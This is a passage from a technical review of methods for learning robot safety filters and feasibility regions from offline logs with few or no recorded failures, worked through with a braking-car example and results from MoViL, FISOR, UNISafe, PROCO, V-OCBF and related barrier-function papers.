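A real robot arm replayed 50 recorded Jenga runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 8 percent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 percent with the filter that guarded only against recorded failures. Every recorded run had originally failed, so the test shows the benefit of intervening but not how often UNISafe would stop a good move.

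### How one wrong exclusion spreads

Excluding a feasible state can also remove the states that lead to it. Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), makes this easy to follow because it builds the region by removing states in rounds. It starts with K₀, the set of all states that break no rule. Then

K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action leads to another state in K_k.

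K_k therefore contains the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps. The car that brakes fully from 24 m and 20 m/s is at 8 m after one step, at 0 m after two and past the line after three. The first three rounds correctly remove its states at 0 m, 8 m and 24 m, one per round in that order.

A wrongly removed state never returns, whereas a later round can still remove a state that was wrongly kept. Suppose the driver brakes at 2 m/s² from 100 m and 20 m/s. At one-second intervals, the car reaches 81 m at 18 m/s, 64 m at 16 m/s, and 49 m at 14 m/s. If the learned classifier wrongly removes the state at 49 m, the state at 64 m loses its only continuation in the log and may be removed in the next round. The states at 81 m and 100 m can follow in the two rounds after that, although the driver stopped safely from all of them.

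UNISafe's operator can spread exclusions backward in a similar way, because it treats an uncertain prediction as a violation. A familiar state becomes infeasible if every action the critic evaluates there leads to uncertain predictions. However, further training can correct a mistake in UNISafe's value function, while MoViL's rounds only remove states.

Wang and Zhang therefore protect states from removal if the log shows a safe continuation. If at least k violation-free steps follow a state in the log, round k can't remove it. In the example, the recorded stop would keep the state at 49 m in the set until k exceeded the number of steps left in the run. For other states, the method estimates how often the logged actions lead to the previous round's set, and keeps the state if that frequency is above a minimum, usually 10 percent. A feasible state could still be lost if its safe action appears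 in only 5 percent of the records.

In tests on eight robot tasks, removing the protection lowered the average reward and raised the average cost. On the DroneCircle task, raising the minimum from 0.005 to 0.2 lowered both cost and reward, but raising it to 0.3 brought the cost back up and lowered the reward further. Being too conservative can thus make a controller less safe, possibly because it has to rely on a cruder fallback whenever it rejects a good action.

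Wang and Zhang also compared learned regions with the true region for a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle. MoViL wrongly excluded 0.62 percent of the feasible states and wrongly included 0.42 percent of the infeasible ones. FISOR wrongly excluded 5.52 percent of the feasible states and included no infeasible ones. The log had 200,000 steps of varied steering, many of them near the obstacle, so FISOR was over-conservative even without a gap in the data. Random steering produces many dangerous actions in feasible states, and these raise the average that FISOR uses to estimate V_h.

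MoViL's guarantee covers states where the behavior policy has at least a fixed chance of staying in the region. For a driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s², that region ends at 100 m, so MoViL doesn't recover the driver's missing 75 m.

### How much of the region survives?

Few studies report how much of the feasible region a filter keeps, so the loss from pessimism is hard to measure. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) reports a "safe set volume" for several methods on a simulated car with an obstacle. The paper's method, also called V-OCBF, learns a barrier function from logged actions with the same kind of lopsided average as FISOR. Its safe set volume was 92.6 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for the conservative barrier function, 90.1 percent for FISOR, 83.3 percent for a barrier function trained with generated unsafe states, and 81.9 percent for a plain barrier function.

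The car's speed, turning rate and obstacle size imply that the true feasible region is about 95 percent of the tested states. The conservative barrier lost about 4 percentage points of that, and the plain one about 13. This is surprising because Tayal and colleagues say conservative barrier functions often substantially underestimate the safe region.

The way they measured volume probably explains this. They started the car from more than 100,000 random states and counted how often it stayed safe, which tests how well each controller avoids the obstacle, not how many states its filter accepts. A filter that classed most of the area as infeasible could still score highly if it steered well. The training data also came from 1,500 runs with random steering and starting points all over the area, so the test included few unfamiliar states for a filter to reject.

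Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, count refusals directly. They study a different cause of over-conservatism, which is that the filter's input omits relevant information. Suppose a filter for the car received only the distance to the wall. At 50 m, a car at 20 m/s can stop and a car at 30 m/s can't, but the filter receives the same input for both, so it has to refuse the slow car if it must never accept the fast one.

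They group similar states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If one cell holds 8 safe and 2 unsafe steps and another holds 10 safe ones, the overlap is 8/18, or 44 percent. They prove that this is the smallest share of safe steps a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe step. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe step, including all the safe steps in that cell.

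Their test used a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The overlap was 96 to 97 percent for a filter that used the world model's compressed state, which had lost the block's position, and 44 to 46 percent for one that used a separate encoder trained on the safety labels. Mootz and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on both representations and set each to miss about 2 percent of unsafe actions. The classifier on the world model's state rejected 30 percent of safe actions, and the planner reached 39 percent of its reachable goals. With the separate encoder, the classifier rejected 16 percent of safe actions and the planner reached 72 percent of its reachable goals, the same as with no filter.

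The filter on the world model's state was conservative, but many of its refusals were evidently of the wrong actions. It accepted 15 percent of the unsafe actions that the block caused, compared with 3 percent for the separate encoder.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells and on the log containing unsafe steps. In this test, 17 percent of the recorded steps were unsafe. On a log with no violations, the overlap is zero for every encoder, even one that ignores the wall, so it can't measure how much is lost through pessimism when the boundary is missing from the data.

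### Caution that follows the evidence

UNISafe can keep a robot out of unseen regions even when entering them would break no rule. For this reason, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) argues for a filter that becomes more cautious only when its predictions start to fail. The filter adjusts the point at which it takes control according to recent errors in the critic's predictions. Its warning score stayed at zero in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

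Cao and Bansal instead measure, at each step, the distance between the state the world model predicted and the state inferred from the latest camera image. Recent errors set the radius of an uncertainty set, a ball of plausible states around the next prediction. The radius grows, up to a cap, after an error exceeds it and shrinks after an error falls within it, with a target of about 20 percent of errors exceeding it. The filter then uses the worst V_h in the ball rather than the value at the predicted state.

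Suppose the model predicts that the car will be 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, where V_h is −5. If recent errors suggest the distance could be off by 2 m, the worst-case V_h is −3 and the car may continue. If it could be off by 6 m, the worst-case V_h is +1 and the filter takes over. With an accurate model, the filter therefore rarely overrides the controller, even in places the log never covered.

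In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturbed the model by changing its time step or delaying its camera images. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these disturbances, but it repeatedly classed the situation as OOD and the robot often stalled. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate. On a real arm with delayed images, it rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative.

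*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) takes a related approach, using a confidence signal to choose among filters that range from least to most conservative. The least conservative filter applies within the conditions the system was designed for, and the most conservative applies outside them. The benefit depends on whether the confidence signal falls before the system is in danger.

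Prediction error can appear too late for the same reason. A world model that overestimates how hard the car can brake shows no error while the car cruises or brakes gently. The error appears only when the car brakes hard, and by then the car may not have enough room to stop.

An adaptive filter also needs a critic that can distinguish unsafe states from safe ones. The arm's critic, V_h, could learn this because 1,286 of the 3,000 training runs failed. A critic trained only on safe data may have V_h = −1 everywhere, in which case the worst value in a ball of any size is −1.

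## Can artificial unsafe examples replace missing ones?

A feasibility classifier trained only on a safe log can fit the data by labeling every state safe. Several methods therefore generate states that the log doesn't contain, label them unsafe, and train the classifier on them alongside the real data. The classifier then learns a boundary somewhere between the recorded and generated states. But nobody has observed a failure from the generated states, so each unsafe label is an assumption.

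### One example at 60 m

Suppose someone adds a state 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s to the cautious driver's log and labels it unsafe. The car can stop in 25 m, so this is a false negative example, meaning a feasible state labelled unsafe. Assume the classifier puts the boundary midway between the nearest safe and unsafe examples, as a maximum-margin classifier does. The nearest safe example is at 100 m, so the learned boundary is at 80 m. If the nearest unsafe example had been at 20 m, where the car can't stop in time, the boundary would have been at 60 m, so the false example moves it 20 m farther from the wall.

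A car that can't brake harder than 2 m/s² needs 100 m to stop, so the label at 60 m would be correct, but the boundary at 80 m would be dangerous. Both cars produce the same log, so it's impossible to tell from the log which error the example has caused.

In general, let g be the distance from the edge of the recorded states to the true safety boundary, and let s be the distance from the same edge to the nearest unsafe example. The learned boundary lies s/2 beyond the recorded states, so its error is

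s/2 − g.

A negative error means the estimated safe region is too conservative, and a positive error means it includes unsafe states. With s = 40 m, the error is −55 m for the car with good brakes (g = 75 m) and +20 m for the car with weak brakes (g = 0).

The number of examples doesn't appear in this formula. A thousand more unsafe examples between the wall and 60 m would leave the boundary at 80 m, while a single one at 99 m would move it to 99.5 m. Correct labels don't solve the problem either. If the learner had an unsafe example at every distance up to 25 m and none beyond, the boundary would still be at 62.5 m, because the log has no safe examples between 25 and 100 m.

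The number of artificial unsafe examples matters where they overlap with recorded safe ones. A classifier trained with cross-entropy predicts the share of unsafe labels among similar states, so ten artificial unsafe examples among five recorded safe ones would make it reject states the driver passed through safely.

### A fence around the demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, place the artificial examples in a thin shell around the data. They surround each demonstrated state with a small ball and sample unsafe states just outside the combined balls. They then train a barrier function B, here with B ≤ 0 for safe states, to reach at least γ_u at every sample in the shell. Let L be the fastest rate at which B can change with distance, and let ε be the farthest that any point in the shell lies from a sample. If

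ε < γ_u / L,

then B can't fall to zero between samples, so it is positive throughout the shell and the learned safe set stays inside the balls.

Robey and colleagues prove that a controller can remain in this set forever. The proof requires known dynamics, balls that contain no rule-breaking states, and recorded actions that satisfy the barrier's rate limit with some margin. It doesn't require the states in the shell to be dangerous. The labels keep the controller where the expert's actions show how to stay safe, so labeling a safe state unsafe shrinks the region the controller can use but doesn't break the guarantee. For the cautious driver, that region would end near 100 m at 20 m/s.

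The shell of artificial unsafe examples also makes the learned safe set smaller than the region the data covers, because B needs some distance to rise from clearly negative to clearly positive. In a two-dimensional test, the data covered a ring with radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, and the learned safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, roughly 53 percent of the area. The safety rule only required each coordinate to stay at or below 1, so the hole in the middle of the ring was also safe, even though the shell had put unsafe examples there. Robey and colleagues propose leaving such a hole free of artificial examples if every path from it to an unsafe state crosses the learned safe set.

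The number of points needed to fill a shell grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten points along each axis make 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six. For a six-dimensional test with two aircraft, the team instead drew unsafe examples from separations of up to 1.1 times the permitted minimum. The learned barrier kept the aircraft safely separated for every starting position tested, but choosing the unsafe examples this way required knowing the minimum separation.

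In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) avoid the sampling by relabelling the outermost recorded states as unsafe. To identify these states, they list each state's k nearest neighbours in the log and count how often each state appears in the other states' lists. States at the edge of the data usually appear less often.

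Suppose the log holds one state for every whole metre from 100 to 200 m from the wall, all at 20 m/s, and k is 2. The state at 150 m appears in the lists of 149 and 151 m, so its count is 2. The state at 100 m appears only in the list of 101 m, so its count is 1 and a cutoff of 1 labels it unsafe. The same cutoff also labels the state at 200 m unsafe, even though it is farthest from the wall, because the count depends only on how the data is spread.

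These labels contradict the evidence, because the expert was in those states and stayed safe. In a simulated lane-keeping test, Lindemann and colleagues set the cutoff so that 40 percent of the recorded safe states became boundary points. The count can also pick out interior states. When Yang and Sibai applied the method to a simulated pendulum, it labelled states near the upright goal position as unsafe.

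### Actions the demonstrator rarely takes

An action that a careful demonstrator avoids may lead somewhere dangerous. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) use this idea in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* to label states as unsafe. They train an imitation model to estimate how likely the demonstrator is to take each action in a given state. At each recorded state, they draw random actions, keep those whose likelihood falls below a threshold, and use a learned dynamics model to simulate each one for one time step. The resulting states become the unsafe examples for a barrier function.

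From 100 m at 20 m/s, the cautious driver always brakes at 2 m/s², so both coasting and full braking count as unlikely. If a time step lasts 0.05 seconds, coasting leads to 99 m at 20 m/s, just outside the recorded states. Full braking leads to 99 m at 19.6 m/s. The recorded states include every distance over 96 m at that speed, so the method would label a state inside the driver's own safe region as unsafe, only because full braking was an unlikely action.

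Under the midpoint rule, the boundary also depends on the length of the time step, but not on the brakes. With the example at 99 m, the boundary is at 99.5 m. If a step lasted one second, coasting would lead to 80 m and the boundary would be at 90 m.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the method on camera images in two simulations. In one, a round robot had to cross a room with a square obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drove along a corridor with four right-angle turns, while its reference controller, which the filter corrects, only drove straight ahead. They compared the barrier with a filter that allows only actions the demonstrator was likely to take, and with one that avoids actions for which several dynamics models make different predictions. The table shows the share of time spent in collision (or outside the room, for the robot). Intervention is the summed squared difference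 between the filter's actions and the reference controller's. For the two comparison filters, the table shows results from the setting with the fewest collisions.

| Filter | Robot: time in collision | Robot: intervention | Car: time in collision | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Likely actions only | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
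| Model disagreement | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier had fewer collisions than the likely-actions filter and intervened less. The likely-actions filter checks only the current action, whereas a barrier's rate limit slows the system's approach to the edge of the data.

The room was a favourable test, however. The robot controls its velocity directly and can stop at once, so its feasible region extends up to the obstacle. The log held 5,000 runs of random movement, and the team kept only runs without a violation, so the data probably reached almost to that edge. One step beyond the data was therefore often a real collision, which makes g close to zero. The car's log was sparser, with 450 five-second runs driven by a person.

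Castañeda and colleagues offer no guarantee, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at sampled points. They also assume that no recorded state is already infeasible, which can be false if the log includes halted runs.

### Leaving nearby states unlabelled

Instead of labelling every unvisited state unsafe, a learner can treat it as unlabelled, so that it may turn out to belong to either class. Learning from one labelled class and a mixture of both is called positive-unlabelled learning. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use the demonstrations as the positive class and work in rounds:

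1. Train a policy to earn reward under the current estimate of the constraint.
2. Keep the runs that earn more than the matching demonstration. The method assumes that each of these runs breaks the rule somewhere.
3. Within these runs, label a state infeasible only if its average distance to the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold d_r.
4. Train a classifier on the demonstrations and all the infeasible examples found so far, then repeat.

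The training loss mostly excludes states closer than d_r to the demonstrations, which helps prevent the conflict between safe and unsafe labels. The method requires a known reward and a place to run the policy, such as a simulator.

The threshold d_r takes the place of the missing evidence. If we measure distance only in metres at 20 m/s, a d_r of 40 m labels generated states under 60 m from the wall as infeasible. A d_r of 75 m would make every label correct for the car that stops in 25 m, but choosing 75 m requires already knowing the car's stopping distance. A late-braking run would also pass the reward test in step 2, even though it breaks no rule. Peng and Billard describe d_r as the user's belief about the size of the infeasible region, and they accept that such a parameter is generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the same demonstrations. For a simulated running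 robot with an 18-dimensional state, they set d_r by guessing that about 80 percent of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were infeasible.

In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target among tall cylinders, the method learned a constraint from ten demonstrations. The constraint covered 94 percent of the truly infeasible space, but only 48 percent of the space it marked as infeasible really was. Most of its errors were therefore over-conservative, and the arm could still work safely, with the resulting policy breaking the true rule on 0.47 percent of steps. The method learned a speed limit more accurately, with an overlap between the learned and true infeasible sets of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy broke the speed limit on 3.5 percent of steps, compared with 28 percent for an earlier inverse constraint method.

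In a related approach, *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) trains a classifier to separate demonstrated states from generated ones, then adjusts the classifier's threshold. If one in five visits to a state comes from the demonstrations, the classifier's score for "demonstrated" is 0.2, and a threshold of 0.1 would accept the state as feasible. But the cautious driver never visits 60 m at 20 m/s, so an accurate classifier would give that state a score of zero, and no positive threshold would accept it.

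### A controller that ignores safety

A controller that pursues the task without regard for safety tends to enter the states that a safe expert avoids, so it is a natural source of unsafe examples. Yang and Sibai use a reference controller of this kind together with inverse constraint learning. They train a constraint function ĉ toward +1 at states that a filtered version of the controller visits and toward −1 at states that the expert visits. If a share q of the visits to some state comes from the controller, the squared error there is smallest at

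ĉ = 2q − 1.

A state counts as unsafe when ĉ reaches a threshold δ. With δ = 0.6, this requires q to be at least 0.8, which means the controller visits the state at least four times as often as the expert does. Each round adds the new constraint to the filter and generates new runs. Finally, the team samples fresh runs, labels their states with ĉ, and trains a barrier function on the labeled states.

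A reference controller that brakes late would pass through 60 m at 20 m/s. The cautious driver never reaches that state, so ĉ would be 1 there and the method would produce the same false negative example, this time from a believable trajectory.

Yang and Sibai compared their barrier with one based on relabelled outermost states and with one trained on the true safety labels. Each cell shows the collision rate followed by the success rate.

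| Task | Outermost states relabelled | Inferred constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that controls its velocity | 0% / 9.8% | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% / 95.0% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3% / 6.4% | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 75.0% / 0% | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The in-distribution barrier had a collision rate of 2.8 percent on the pendulum and 65.7 percent on the quadrotor. On the pendulum, many of its artificial unsafe states lay among densely recorded safe ones. Yang and Sibai expect this problem to be milder in high-dimensional spaces, which fits the method's better results on camera images.

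Extra unsafe labels didn't reliably make the controllers safer. Relabelling safe states as unsafe led to frequent collisions and task failures on both the car and the quadrotor. A safety filter uses the slope of the barrier function to choose actions, so misplaced labels may have both shrunk the learned safe region and caused the filter to steer the system in the wrong direction.

The inferred constraint had an advantage in these tests. The experts were safe controllers built for the same tasks as the reference controllers, so there was little reason other than safety for their behavior to differ.

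Yang and Sibai compared two sources of final training states for the velocity-controlled robot. With states from the unfiltered reference controller, the robot had no collisions and succeeded in 80.6 percent of runs. With states pooled from the filtered policies across all training rounds, it collided in 2.2 percent of runs and succeeded in 78.6 percent. They suspect that the constraint was inaccurate in the early rounds, so the policies from those rounds visited different states from the ones the robot met in use. Only the difference in collision rates is larger than the variation between runs.

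Sampling only from the final filtered policy would also leave few unsafe examples for training the barrier, because that policy has already learned to avoid the states it treats as unsafe.

The team also found that a poor choice of the threshold δ could sharply worsen performance. They used 0.6 for the velocity-controlled robot and the quadrotor, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They recommend searching for a good value on validation data, but comparing collision rates across values would require trial runs.

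### When do artificial examples work?

Artificial examples work best when the recorded states already reach the safety boundary and the generated ones begin just beyond it, which makes both terms in s/2 − g small. When the boundary is far away, artificial examples can still keep a controller safely inside the data, provided the expert's actions show how to remain there. They can't recover the road between 25 and 100 m, because that would require choosing s to match a gap that can't be determined from the log.

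A small s protects against mistaking unsafe states for safe ones, but it also limits where the system can go. Vishwakarma and colleagues, who label everything the learner does as unsafe, tested two versions of their method on a small robot car, with 20 trials each. Neither version hit an obstacle, while the same learners without the barrier collided in 10 and 6 of their 20 trials. But the first version reached its goal only once, and the second 13 times. They attribute the first version's low success rate mainly to the move from simulation to hardware and to its lack of planning. They also warn that the method can suppress safe behaviour when the expert data covers only a few of the valid strategies.

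A softer label avoids committing to a definite boundary. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs to the demonstrations and uses log φ(s) as a safety penalty. The penalty is −0.7 at φ = 0.5 and −4.6 at φ = 0.01. As φ falls, the learner gives more weight to this penalty and less to the task reward. The method also caps the estimated value of unfamiliar states, using similar demonstrated states as a reference.

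The experiments used 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with further practice in the simulator. On PointGoal1, where a robot must reach goals among scattered hazards, the paper's method had an average safety cost of 34, compared with 49 to 61 for unconstrained controllers. Two methods that infer constraints by comparing demonstrations with a learner's own runs did no better than the unconstrained controllers, at about 63. Under different settings, one of them reached 43 but earned almost no reward. On PointCircle2, where the only danger is crossing a boundary, one of these two methods had a cost of 5.5, compared with around 400 for most of the unconstrained controllers. The human demonstrators had a cost of zero on both tasks.

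## How much of the boundary can rules and physics supply?

An artificial unsafe example helps only if someone knows where to put it, which can't be learned from a safe log. Sometimes a written rule can supply the failure set, and physics can supply the dynamics.

For the cautious driver, a map gives the wall's position but not the safety boundary, which also depends on stopping distance. A car at speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, where a is its maximum deceleration, and a can't be measured from gentle driving.

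### What would reveal the brakes?

Suppose the log also records the brake pedal's position u, from 0 (released) to 1 (fully pressed), and the driver has used positions up to 0.25. In that range, the deceleration is 8u m/s², so the highest deceleration in the log is 2 m/s². A straight line through these records predicts 8 m/s² at full pedal, which happens to be right for this car on a dry road. On a wet road, the gentle stops would look the same, but the tyres might start to slide at 4 m/s², and the car would need 50 m to stop.

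The table shows how much each fact about the brakes narrows the gap at 20 m/s. A distance is certainly feasible if even the weakest brakes consistent with the log and the fact could stop the car within it. It is certainly infeasible if even the strongest could not.

| Fact added to the log and the wall's position | Certainly feasible | Certainly infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 m or more | None |
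| Pressing harder never weakens the braking | 100 m or more | None |
| Deceleration changes by at most 8 m/s² per full pedal travel | 100 m or more | Under 25 m |
| The slope of deceleration against pedal position changes by at most 8 m/s² per full pedal travel | 35 m or more | Under 19.5 m |
| The brakes can deliver exactly 8 m/s² | 25 m or more | Under 25 m |

The limit on how fast deceleration can change rules out very strong brakes but not weak ones, since braking that levels off at 2 m/s² also satisfies it. It would therefore supply correct unsafe examples without enlarging the proven safe region. The limit on how fast the slope can change does enlarge that region. The logged slope is 8, so the deceleration at full pedal is at least 2 + 8 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.75²/2 = 5.75 m/s², which stops the car within 35 m.

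Smoothness is still an assumption about untried pedal positions, and tyres that suddenly lock would violate it. Tyre physics is a better source. The maximum deceleration on a level road is roughly the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration, or 0.8 × 9.8 ≈ 7.8 m/s² for a typical dry surface. An engineer can measure friction on an empty test track, away from any wall.

Some rules need much less physics. If a robot must stay under a speed limit and can slow down within a step or two, its safety boundary is close to the limit itself. By contrast, the car's boundary is 1 m from the wall at 4 m/s and 25 m away at 20 m/s, so no fixed margin around the wall is right at both speeds.

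### PROCO: from a written rule to a safety critic

PROCO, Xue and colleagues' method for logs with few or no violations, combines a written safety rule with a learned dynamics model. A language model first receives the rule in plain English, an explanation of each number in the robot's observation, and an instruction to be a little stricter than the rule. It then writes a short program that labels any observation safe or unsafe.

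PROCO requires the program to flag all 100 recorded unsafe samples that the team set aside for this check, and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe states in the log. If the program fails either test, the language model receives the result and tries again, with up to ten attempts.

In the Push2 tasks, for example, a robot must stay more than 0.3 m from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program flagged any state within 0.3 m of a hazard or 0.45 m of a pillar, which included only 2 percent of the safe states. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 m and flagged 40 percent of them. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 m, and PROCO accepted it.

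PROCO next generates imagined violations. It trains seven networks on the log to predict the next state and keeps the five that do best on held-out data. The current policy picks actions from logged states, PROCO adds random noise to those actions, and each of the five networks predicts the next state. If the program flags any of the five predictions, the step counts as unsafe. PROCO keeps only the unsafe imagined steps.

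Finally, the program relabels the real log, and the feasibility critic trains on it together with the imagined violations. For an imagined step, the target uses the highest V_h among the five predicted next states, so the critic's estimates are more conservative where the networks disagree. The reward critic and the policy train only on real steps.

The strict program compensates for the short predictions by widening the unsafe zone. A car 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s is two seconds from hitting it, so a prediction that covers a fraction of a second can't reach the collision. Widening the zone puts infeasible states closer to states the program flags, which leaves the networks fewer steps in which to make errors.

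However, the width of the accepted zone depends on the log rather than on how hard the car can brake. Suppose the log contains only complete approaches, in which the car brakes at 2 m/s² from 100 m away until it stops at the wall. With t seconds left, the car is t² metres from the wall. Each approach lasts 10 seconds, so a program that flags the last 10 to 30 percent of it has a margin of 1 to 9 m. This margin is the same whether the car can brake at 2 m/s² or 20 m/s². Every approach also ends inside the flagged zone, so the critic would carry the "violation" back along each stop and classify much of a safe drive as infeasible.

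### What do the guarantees assume?

Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO's critic gives every action in every infeasible state a value above zero if γ is close enough to 1. They assume that every infeasible state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, H*, whatever the controller does. This assumption is reasonable for the car, which hits the wall within seconds. It can fail for a pendulum that a weak motor balances near upright, because the pendulum takes longer to fall the closer it starts to the point of no return.

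The more doubtful assumption is that the true next state is always among the networks' predictions. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are rarely this accurate. For the driver's car, at least one network trained only on gentle stops would have to predict the result of full braking exactly.

The proof also uses every combination of networks over H* steps. With five networks and ten steps, that is almost 10 million futures from a single state, whereas PROCO predicts one step. Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would cover only the error of classing an infeasible state as feasible, so a critic that classed every state as infeasible would satisfy it.

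A second theorem allows for errors in the model. Let δ be the largest one-step error, measured by total variation distance, which is 0 when the predicted and true probabilities match and 1 when they don't overlap. With FISOR's labels of −1 and 25, if a violation is certain t steps ahead, the bound becomes

Q_h ≥ 26·γ^t·(1 − t·δ) − 1.

With γ = 0.99, the bound stays positive for violations up to 90 steps ahead when δ = 0.01, but only up to nine steps ahead when δ = 0.1. This is a theoretical reason to use a strict program and short predictions.

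The formula is more useful as a design guide than as a guarantee. Xue and colleagues define δ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the total variation distance, and the KL divergence can be smaller. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the total variation distance is 0.1, so the published bound can understate the effect of model error. Total variation has its own problem in a deterministic world, where the true outcome has no spread. A network that spreads its prediction over even a millimetre is then at distance 1 from the truth, the maximum, however close the prediction is.

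Under the third theorem, which makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, adding PROCO to another method leaves V_h at each logged state either positive or at least as high as before. Xue and colleagues conclude that PROCO can't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger.

The proof treats V_h as a quantile, whose sign depends only on how many values are above zero, but FISOR's expectile also depends on how large those values are. In the earlier example with 40 percent dangerous actions, the expectile was 0.79. If the value of those actions drops from 25 to 5, the expectile becomes −0.59 and the state changes from infeasible to feasible.

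In the experiments, adding PROCO to other methods sometimes raised their cost. The cost of LSPC rose from 2.19 to 5.86 on the Hopper velocity task and from 0 to 2.08 on Walker2d. The cost of CAPS rose from 0.39 to 2.83 on Walker2d.

### Large safety gains, little reward

PROCO reduced FISOR's average cost on the 17 safe-only tasks from 10.70 to 0.60, where 1 is the limit, and made it safe on 15 tasks instead of none. FISOR's cost fell on every task. PROCO also reduced the average cost of CAPS from 4.96 to 0.69 and that of LSPC from 6.99 to 1.44, making them safe on 12 and 8 tasks respectively. Four of FISOR's 15 safe tasks had costs between 0.86 and 0.99, so the count could change with different random seeds.

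FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Some of this loss was unavoidable because part of its reward had come from breaking the rule. But on the 12 navigation tasks, the average reward fell from 0.52 to 0.09, and on CarButton1 it was slightly below that of the worst logged run. A robot that barely moves can also avoid hazards. Xue and colleagues did not compare PROCO with a controller that stands still, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from finding the boundary and how much from inactivity.

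The result was better on the HalfCheetah velocity task, where the cost fell from 16.13 to zero and the robot kept a reward of 0.48, down from 1.03.

The team also removed parts of PROCO one at a time.

| Version | Average reward | Average cost (limit 1) | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR without PROCO | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| No dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
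| No relabelling of the real log | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 |
| No noise added to imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 |
| No instruction to be stricter than the rule | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
| No checks on the program | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |
| All imagined data used for every critic and the policy | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 |

The version without a dynamics model only applies the strict program to the real log, and it achieved 93 percent of the total reduction in cost. Most of the benefit can therefore come from the rule, which gives the critic some violations to propagate. Adding the model halved the remaining cost, mainly on the navigation tasks, where the average fell from 1.66 to 0.79. Momentum and steering matter more on those tasks than they do for a speed limit.

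No version earned an average reward above 0.19, so removing any single part doesn't recover what was lost.

### How much did PROCO rely on failures and good predictions?

The full method does use failure data, because PROCO checks the program against the 100 unsafe samples, though it doesn't train the critic on them. The version with no checks uses no failures, but it was safe on only eight tasks. It also drops the check against safe states, which a log like the driver's could supply. Xue and colleagues did not test a version that kept only the safe-state check.

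In the Walker2d task, real failures revealed a measurement problem that was not apparent from the written rule. The robot must stay below a speed of 2.3415, and the first program flagged anything within 5 percent of that limit. It should have caught every violation but missed two of the 100, because the log records the speed at the end of each step and the robot can go faster during the step. A 10 percent margin still missed one, so the language model widened it to 15 percent.

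Longer predictions made the controller much less safe. The average cost rose from 0.60 with one-step predictions to 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. With five steps, the cost averaged 6.18 on the navigation tasks but 0.18 on the velocity tasks. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the navigation dynamics, which were harder for the networks to learn.

The choice of language model mattered less. OpenAI's o4-mini, the default, gave an average cost of 0.60, compared with 0.61 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.97 for DeepSeek R1. All three date from 2025, and a newer model might need fewer attempts. People had already supplied the essential facts, such as the 0.3 m limit and the meaning of each sensor reading, and Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead. Either way, the rule must depend on quantities that the observation contains or implies,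 and PROCO doesn't yet work with camera images.

Xue and colleagues also compared the signs of PROCO's feasibility values with those of a FISOR critic trained on many real violations. The two mostly agreed, and PROCO almost never classed a state as feasible when the FISOR critic classed it as infeasible. This is good evidence that PROCO rarely labels unsafe states as safe, but the comparison would miss any errors the two critics share. An overly conservative critic would also label few unsafe states as safe, and given the low rewards, PROCO's critic may well be too conservative.

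### V-OCBF: a known rule without imagined data

V-OCBF, the barrier function method of Tayal and colleagues, assumes that h is known exactly. For a simulated car, h is the obstacle's radius minus the car's distance from its centre, and for running robots, it is the robot's speed minus the speed limit. The method still has to learn from the log which currently safe states lead to violations.

One of their tests, in which a boat must avoid rocks in a river, shows why distance isn't enough. The current pushes the boat at speeds up to 2, while the boat's engine can add at most 1 in any direction. A boat just upstream of a rock has the same h as one the same distance downstream, but the current carries only the upstream boat toward the rock. V-OCBF kept the boat safe in 97.6 percent of runs, compared with 88.4 percent for the best alternative.

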